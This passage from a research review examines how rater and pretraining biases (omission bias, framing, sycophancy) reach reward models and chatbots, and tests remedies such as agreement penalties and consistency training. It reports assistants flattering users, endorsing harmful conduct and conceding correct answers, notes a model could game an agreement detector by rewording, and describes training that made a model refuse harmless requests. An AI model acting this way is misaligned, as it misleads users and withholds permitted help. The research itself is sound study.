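A reward model also begins as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether that starting model still influences the reward model's scores after training on raters' preferences. They studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

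Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were small to medium (d = 0.40 to 0.43). In an earlier study, one developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data. For the question about the greatest thing, the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning.

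They also trained their own reward models from the two families, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. When they added a third family, Qwen, it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

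The experiment weakens the assumption that a reward model's preferences come only from its raters. However, preferring "freedom" to "love" is not a cognitive bias, and nobody has shown that omission bias persists in the same way. If a reward model had already learned from its training text to favour inaction, the raters' 60 to 40 preference in the vaccine example might produce a score gap larger than 0.41, particularly if few comparisons concerned moral questions. Developers could then easily attribute the whole gap to the raters.

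### Whether the findings conflict

Cheung and colleagues trace two biases to fine-tuning by comparing a model before and after it. The cross-tuning study attributes biases mainly to the base model, but it compares models that have all been fine-tuned, to explain the differences among them. The two conclusions can both be true because they rest on different comparisons.

For belief bias on valid arguments, fine-tuning made the bias visible, but the base model largely determined its direction. OLMo and T5 scored close to zero as base models (0.04 and −0.03). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, so comparing the models only before and after fine-tuning would suggest that it caused both biases. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data sets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones.

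Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that fine-tuning brings out biases already latent in the base model. That fits their results, but they did not measure the latent biases directly. Omission and yes–no biases may also behave differently from the others. The cross-tuning result summarises 32 biases, so one or two could depend mainly on fine-tuning data without changing the overall pattern.

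Omission bias also varies within a model family. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight fine-tuned models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked, and in the other the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, and the researchers count this as omission bias. The Llama 3.1 chatbot with 8 billion parameters did so in 49 per cent of dilemmas, while the version with 70 billion did so in only 11 per cent. Chatbot training evidently does not produce the same amount of omission bias in every model. (In the Gemma models, by contrast, the side-effect gap after fine-tuning grew with size.)

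A tendency to say "no" can also look like omission bias on this measure, because "no" means inaction in both versions. The smaller Llama model said "no" to about 72 per cent of the questions. A model that said "no" to a random 72 per cent would say it in both versions of a dilemma 52 per cent of the time, and so appear to have slightly more omission bias than Llama. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 per cent on this measure but zero on the measures that subtract average answers. A base model could therefore look biased or unbiased depending on how the researcher calculates the score.

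Fine-tuning might also introduce only one of the preferences that Huang separated. In Claude Haiku 4.5, preferences for the word "no" and for the last option contributed about equally to a pull of −0.74, so a test comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would need to measure them separately.

### Training on judgements from different frames

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on judgements that people had given under different frames, which would be the most direct test of whether a framing effect passes from people to models. The closest precedent is from Balagopalan and colleagues, who trained classifiers on labels gathered with two kinds of question and found that the difference between the labels carried over to the classifiers.

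For the disease problem, researchers could randomly assign raters to read about either lives saved or lives lost, and ask which of two recommendations they prefer. They would record both groups' preferences under the same neutral prompt, which states how many people live and how many die. If the prompts kept the original wording, a model might learn to react to the words "saved" and "die" without any influence from the raters. The researchers would then fine-tune one copy of a base model on each group's preferences and test both copies on new, neutrally worded cases. Since the copies' training would differ only in the frame the raters read, a consistent difference over several seeds would have to come from the frame's effect on the raters' judgements.

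The choice of cases matters because RLHF can hide a framing effect as well as enlarge it. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer approval of the vaccine under one description and 60 per cent under the other. By the earlier formula, two models that started evenly split would approve it 80 and 60 per cent of the time with a penalty weight of 1, the same 20-point gap as the raters. With a weight of 0.1, they would approve it nearly 100 and 98 per cent of the time, a gap of about 2 points.

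If raters instead split as Tversky and Kahneman's students did on the disease problem, where 72 per cent chose the certain programme in one frame and 22 per cent in the other, the same weight of 0.1 would widen the 50-point gap to almost 100 points. A researcher who used only the vaccine case and optimised strongly could wrongly conclude that the frame shown to raters had made no difference.

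## Evidence from assistants in use: agreement with the user

Nobody has yet traced omission bias or a framing effect from raters' judgements into a chatbot in public use. Researchers have got further with sycophancy, which here includes flattery, unwarranted approval and agreement with false beliefs. They have measured how often raters prefer agreement, how a reward model scores it, how often assistants agree when they should not, and how this affects people seeking advice.

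Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the researchers asked for comments on an argument and added that they really liked it or really disliked it. The assistants commented more favourably on the same argument when the researchers claimed to like it. In another test, the researchers replied to the assistant's factual answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

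### How strongly raters prefer agreement

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature received a value of 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

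P(rater prefers the first answer) = logistic(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)

Here f is the value of a feature and w is its weight, or how much the feature matters when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers. RLHF can amplify an effect this small. If two answers were otherwise equal and raters preferred the agreeing one by 56 to 44, RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 50 to about 92 per cent. Real answers are rarely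 equal in other respects, so the outcome depends on the conditions that Shapira and colleagues derived.

A preference for agreement is only a bias if the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model judged each claim, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

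| Preference data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two data sets and 52 per cent in the third. The 59 per cent figure happens to be close to the invented 60 to 40 split in the vaccine example, though here the answers' other qualities were not held equal.

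Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Their conclusion seems fair for HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Voters on that site compare answers to their own questions, so they may want to hear that they behaved well. However, the Chatbot Arena result is a single figure from a large table, and it relies on a language model's classification of which moral claims are invalid.

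Raters may also value a gentle manner more than endorsement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for sycophancy in personal matters, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

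### From ratings to a trained model

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write persuasive answers agreeing with each one. The reward model scored these answers higher than a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions, so their mistakes probably reflect difficulty in recognising that a persuasive answer is false. Testing whether people prefer answers that agree with them would require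 raters who hold the misconceptions.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-N selection, two kinds became less common: adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating the mistake and praising whatever the user liked both became more common. The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by putting a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-N selection consistently gave more sycophantic answers with the ordinary version than with this one.

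Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the training text or the example answers had probably contributed to it. The reward model had also learned partly from AI judgements of harmlessness, so its scores are an imperfect guide to what it learned from human raters.

An AI judge's written instructions can introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had Claude write scoring instructions for each. Although their request did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised that value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

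The training method scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A slight preference for agreement can therefore strongly influence training when the answers are otherwise similar. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. By the end, the copies trained to emphasise a value had the higher rate for all 20 values.

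This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished chatbots, because only the judge's instructions differed within each pair. But the effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

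OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

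OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. If users' approval helped cause the sycophancy, a trial that relied on their approval was unlikely to reveal it.

OpenAI's account comes closer than any other public account to tracing a deployed model's sycophancy to people's ratings, and OpenAI had the training records. But the company calls it an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. User feedback is therefore a plausible contributor, but the account doesn't show how much of the change that feedback caused.

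### Agreement in newer assistants

Newer models vary widely in how often they inappropriately agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A language model then judged whether each answer agreed when it should have objected, and in checks its judgements matched human ones about 92 per cent of the time. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 per cent for the best model to 48 per cent for the worst. It averaged 34 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

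Many assistants store information about their users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Tests that leave out the profile will therefore underestimate how much the models agree with people they have information about. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures do not show how often real users receive such answers.

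Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which is meant for software developers, while the public uses an app or a website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same requests both ways to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The requests came from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with odds of a sycophantic answer up to 7.6 times as high as through the API. Companies may add instructions, safety filters or memory to the consumer versions, and any of these could explain the difference.

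One of Klem and Peters's measures uses pairs of stories that describe the same moral conflict from opposite sides. In one pair, the first narrator is a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second is the mother. The researchers count it as moral sycophancy if the model tells both narrators that they are not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43 per cent of pairs on its website and 82 per cent through the API, whereas the rate is usually higher on the website.

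The test can detect an inconsistency without a human verdict, but it assumes that somebody in the story was at fault. A person might reasonably think that neither the mother nor the teenager behaved badly. The narrator is also always the one being judged, so a model that is lenient to everybody, or that tends to choose the "not at fault" label, will appear to side with the user. Asking the same question about a story told by a neutral observer would help to distinguish these explanations.

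### Advice about the user's own conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared moral advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

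A third collection contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51 per cent of these posts. In one example from the study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

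The researchers give the human rate of endorsement for these posts as zero because they selected posts that the community had condemned. Individual readers would sometimes have sided with the writer. Cheng and colleagues report that their result also holds against other baselines, including the judgements of online workers. The wording of the question may also have raised the figure of 51 per cent. Answering "no" to "Am I the asshole?" pleases the user, so the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found would look like sycophancy here. That bias can't explain the endorsement of harmful conduct in statements that ask no such question.

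Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

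| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after agreement compared with criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, answer attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Telling participants that an AI had written the answer also made no significant difference, according to an experiment that the published version added to the two in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

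Despite these effects, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13 per cent more willing to consult it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Unlike in Sharma's study of misconceptions, participants were rating a model that had endorsed their own conduct, as users do when they press thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

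Because the experiments compared agreement only with criticism, they can't show whether agreement made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval. The main measures were also intentions that participants reported straight after one conversation, so it is unclear whether anyone's relationships suffered.

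### People who become more biased by working with AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65 per cent of new groups.

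This amplification happened without reinforcement learning. Glickman and Sharot suspected that the classifier relied on the overall bias when individual labels were unreliable. To test this, they trained it on labels that were 53 per cent "sad" but otherwise random, and it classified every group as sad. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3 per cent bias, its own bias was also 3 per cent. If the picture gives no clue to the label, the best guess is always the more common label, even if it is only slightly more common. Noise in ratings can therefore lead a model that picks the most likely answer to exaggerate a small bias.

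Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces, saw the biased classifier's answer after each judgement and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "sad" 50 per cent of the time. While working with it, their initial answers averaged 56 per cent "sad" and reached 61 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its general tendency. When people saw answers from other people instead, their bias did not increase. The classifier's answers were more biased than the other people's, and participants were also more influenced by answers they believed came from an AI.

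In a second task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right. A biased program shifted their estimates in the direction of its error, and an accurate program improved them. Participants underestimated the biased program's influence. A third task used pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. People who had seen these pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

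None of these tasks involves a moral judgement. The face and dot tasks have measurable right answers, and the third task concerns a social stereotype. It is not known whether people would learn omission bias from a chatbot in the same way. Cheng's experiments come closer to moral judgement, but they show people becoming more convinced that they were right in one conflict rather than learning a general bias.

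### From rating to model and back

These findings suggest a possible feedback loop. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his sister asks a chatbot whether he was wrong, is told he wasn't, and gives the answer a thumbs-up. The developer trains the next version partly on such ratings, and that version sides with more of its users. Those users become more sure of themselves and less used to criticism, so they reward agreement even more. The table gives the evidence for each step.

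| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People rate agreement highly | Preference data in Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues; quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues | Measured; weak in some data sets |
| The reward model learns this preference | Persuasive falsehoods preferred to corrections by the Claude 2 reward model | Measured, but that model also learned from AI judgements |
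| Training makes the assistant agree more | Mixed results for Claude 2; OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Partly measured |
| The assistant changes users' judgement | Conflicts in Cheng and colleagues; faces and dots in Glickman and Sharot | Measured over single sessions |
| Changed users give more favourable ratings to agreement | None | Not measured |

Even Glickman and Sharot did not complete the loop, because they never trained a second classifier on the judgements of the people whom the first had influenced. If that last step does not occur, each new version of a chatbot might be somewhat sycophantic, but no more so than the one before. Users might also tire of flattery, which would weaken the loop. Checking this would require following the same people's ratings over months, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference data do not reliably identify the rater.

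Researchers cannot tell where the agreement came from by observing deployed systems. The chatbot that sided with the brother may have learned to do so at any stage of training, from people or from an AI judge. It may also be following the company's instructions or responding to a stored profile of him. Shapira and colleagues write that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction had increased sycophancy. Users' behaviour is just as hard to interpret. If people who often consult an agreeable chatbot apologise less, the chatbot may have changed them, or people who dislike apologising may have chosen it.

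## Trials of methods for preventing and correcting transmitted biases

Developers can try to reduce a bias at any stage of training, even if they don't know which stage produced it. The clearest trials concern sycophancy and the effects of question format, because researchers can usually agree on what counts as an error in these cases. Omission bias is harder to correct, because the correction may also remove a view that some people hold on reflection.

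### Collecting better judgements

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the order in which raters see two answers. Suppose answer A is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and raters also favour whichever answer comes first by 1. The reward model would learn a gap of 2 if A always came first and no gap if A always came second. With a random order, A wins 88 per cent of comparisons when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, or 69 per cent overall, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.8. Shuffling therefore removes the advantage of coming first but makes the learned gap slightly smaller than the real one. It does not affect biases triggered by an answer's content, such as a preference for inaction.

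Ghafouri and colleagues recommend further consistency checks, in which raters see some items again in a later session, some equivalent items in different words, and several items that bear on the same value. Someone who scores the same greeting at 10 and later at 100 probably has no preference about it, so a developer could discard both scores or give them less weight. If scores change with the wording, it is better to improve the question. Each repeated item uses up a rating that could have gone to a new one, so the researchers suggest repeating only a small subset. They do not say how much checking would noticeably improve the data.

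These checks miss raters who misread a question in the same way every time. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A clearer question might solve this. Balagopalan and colleagues showed that the choice of question changes the labels, but the changed labels are not necessarily less biased. Survey research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues found that adding a "don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. A "no preference" button might therefore stop raters from recording some preferences they don't have, but this is an inference from opinion polls.

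Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, and a second person is less likely to hold the same belief. In the preference data from Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was fairly strong even for invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but Chatbot Arena differs from other data sets in many ways. A proper test would give the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to other raters.

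Giving raters more time may not make their judgements less biased. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order and framing effects in philosophers even after a compulsory delay, and Recchia and colleagues found that participants allowed to research a model's answers became more confident in the wrong ones. Extra time could still help raters who are rushing, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness does not explain all of it. Repeated and reworded items reveal inconsistency, but no study has yet shown that a model trained on data screened with them is less biased.

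### Giving consistent raters more weight

A developer who knows how consistent each rater is can use that information when fitting the reward model. One way is to add a number k for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(s(a) − s(b)))

When answer a's score is higher by 1, the formula gives a rater with k = 1 a 73 per cent chance of choosing it, and a rater with k = 0.2 only a 55 per cent chance. The second rater's choices therefore count as weak evidence in training and hardly change the scores.

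Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions are available but doubt they are enough. A low k does not distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on which consideration she happens to notice. The first person's scores contain no information about values, but the second's may be useful once a developer knows what prompted them.

Weighting raters by consistency can also change which judgements a reward model learns. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the more consistent raters were also more severe, so giving them more weight would make the reward model stricter. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the severe raters were right about the requests. Weighting by consistency would not correct omission bias either. A rater who rejects the vaccine under every wording would receive a high k, while one who wavers because she sees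 the force of both arguments would receive a low one. It is still not known whether weighting or filtering would improve a reward model.

### Deducting points for agreement

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores instead of changing the data. Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty, a fixed deduction from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They chose its size so that training never makes such answers more common than they were in the original model. Of all the models that meet this condition, the one trained with their penalty is closest to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced.

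The deduction depends on the multiplier that RLHF applies to each answer's probability, e^(score / penalty weight). Let M₁ be the average multiplier of the agreeing answers and M₀ the average multiplier of the correcting ones. The deduction is:

deduction = penalty weight × ln(M₁ / M₀)

If the result is negative, training would already make agreement rarer, and the deduction is zero.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that the vaccine contains live bacteria, and the original model agrees in 30 per cent of its answers. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.41 higher than every correcting one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, RLHF would raise the share of agreeing answers to 96 per cent. Here the formula deducts 0.41 from the score of each agreeing answer, which cancels the gap and keeps the share at 30 per cent.

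The calculation matters more when scores vary within each group. Suppose half the agreeing answers score 1 and half score 0, while every correction scores 0.5. The two groups have the same average score, so a developer who compared averages would make no deduction. But with a penalty weight of 0.2, training favours the agreeing answers that score 1 so strongly that agreement rises from 30 to 72 per cent. The formula gives a deduction of 0.36, which brings the share back to 30 per cent. All agreeing answers lose the same amount, so training still favours the better-written ones.

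The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what the original model already had. Calculating a separate deduction for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version that applies the same deduction to all prompts containing a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although it may rise on some prompts and fall on others.

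In practice, a program has to decide whether each answer agrees with the user. This program could be another language model, a small classifier or a simple test of the model's internal activations. All of them make mistakes, and training would reward answers that exploit those mistakes. For example, a model might stop writing "you're right" and instead mention only the facts that favour the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues describe their analysis of the remedy as theoretical. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

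The same formula would apply to any behaviour that a program can detect, including recommending inaction, though a developer would have to list the prompts on which that behaviour is wrong. A developer can check beliefs about bacteria against facts, but listing the dilemmas in which inaction is wrong would mean taking a side on a disputed moral question.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Matched pairs can be used for training as well as testing. In consistency training, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, a model first answers a plain question. The developer then adds a cue that should make no difference, such as the user's guess, and fine-tunes the model to still give its original answer.

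Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers, using a cue in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option. For comparison, they trained other copies on the model's answers to questions without a cue. They tested both kinds of model on new tasks and on eight cues that had not appeared in training. Most figures in the table show, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, the figures show how often the model changed its verdict.

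| Cue | Before | Trained on plain questions | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
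| Order of two answers that the model has to judge | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the user's suggestion fell by 86 per cent and the average effect of the other cues by 37 per cent. Some of this came from further training itself, since training without any cues reduced the average by 12 per cent. When the researchers trained with a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20 per cent.

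Accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent, and it fell just as far in the copies trained on plain questions. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4 to 45.0 per cent, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake. The model had apparently learned to disregard some things that the user wanted it to copy.

Training the model to ignore a user's opinion did not make it less sensitive to the order of answers. Chua and colleagues also wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions and found that training did not reduce how much the model's answers varied across the versions. For moral judgement, these failures matter more than the average result, because the clearest errors in human moral judgement come from order and wording.

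Training directly on reworded or reordered questions might work better, but it is hard to find a neutral version whose answers the model can learn to copy. Chua and colleagues point out that nobody can present two answers without putting them in some order. Similarly, describing the disease problem in terms of survivors is no more neutral than describing it in terms of deaths. A developer could use a version that states both numbers, or train the model towards the average of its answers to the two descriptions.

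### Consistency in newer models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the sycophancy experiment on four of Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared Chua's method with a new one that trains the model so that its activations for a question with a cue match those for the same question without the cue, over the text that the two prompts share.

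Before training anything, they tested the idea by copying activations from the plain question into the model while it processed the same question with the cue. In Gemma 2 2B, copying at every layer raised the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying at one intermediate layer raised it only to 65 per cent, so sycophancy in this model evidently does not depend on a single layer. Raimondi and colleagues, by contrast, removed most of the side-effect gap by copying activations at a single layer.

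The next table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. For the last column, the researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation, using its answer to the plain question as the preferred answer and its answer to the question with the cue as the rejected one.

| Model | Before | Training on answers | Training on activations | Preference optimisation |
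|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Both forms of consistency training raised the Gemma models' scores by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve and gained 3 points at most. Preference optimisation worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Training models on their own answers changed their scores on the MMLU exam by less than 2 points. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU score fell from 90 to 66 per cent.

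Consistency training relies on the model's answer to the plain question already being good. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it isn't, the training could make a model consistently unsafe, and for their tests of harmful requests they kept only prompts that the model had originally handled well. The same risk applies to moral biases. If a model rejects the vaccine out of omission bias when asked plainly, consistency training would teach it to reject the vaccine under every other wording. The model would then pass a test for framing effects, but its omission bias would be as strong as before.

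The same study gives an example of overcorrection. The researchers also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. In one test, training on answers reduced Gemini's compliance from 68 to 3 per cent. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98 to 73 per cent in one test and from 90 to 78 per cent in another. These figures do not represent ordinary use, and the researchers expect adding harmless examples to the training to help. Still, training a model to refuse more often may strengthen its general tendency to say "no".

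### Training towards an agreed answer

If experts agree on the right answer, a developer can fine-tune a model to give it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, did this for extrapolation bias, forecasters' tendency to expect a recent trend to continue. They cite earlier work in which telling a model to reason rationally had a negligible effect on this bias.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a model with publicly released weights, series of random numbers and asked it to predict the next ones. In some series each number was unrelated to the last, and in others each number carried over part or all of the last one. Because the researchers had generated the series, they could calculate the best possible forecast. They measured overreaction by checking whether the model's forecasts turned out too high after it had raised them and too low after it had lowered them. On their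 scale, 0 means no overreaction, and more negative numbers mean more overreaction.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored between −0.46 and −0.26. It overreacted most in series where the latest number was irrelevant, as people do. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 30,000 examples, each paired with the best forecast. On new series, its scores moved to between −0.07 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero. Training for the whole project cost a few hundred dollars.

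Their second test, on share prices, is closer to the moral case because nobody could calculate the ideal answer. The researchers trained the model on how shares actually performed from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before this training, the model gave the latest month's return a weight of 0.39, so it expected shares that had risen to keep rising. Afterwards the weight was −0.12, so it expected them to fall back. The model had learned the pattern in its new examples, and the quality of its forecasts will depend on that pattern continuing.

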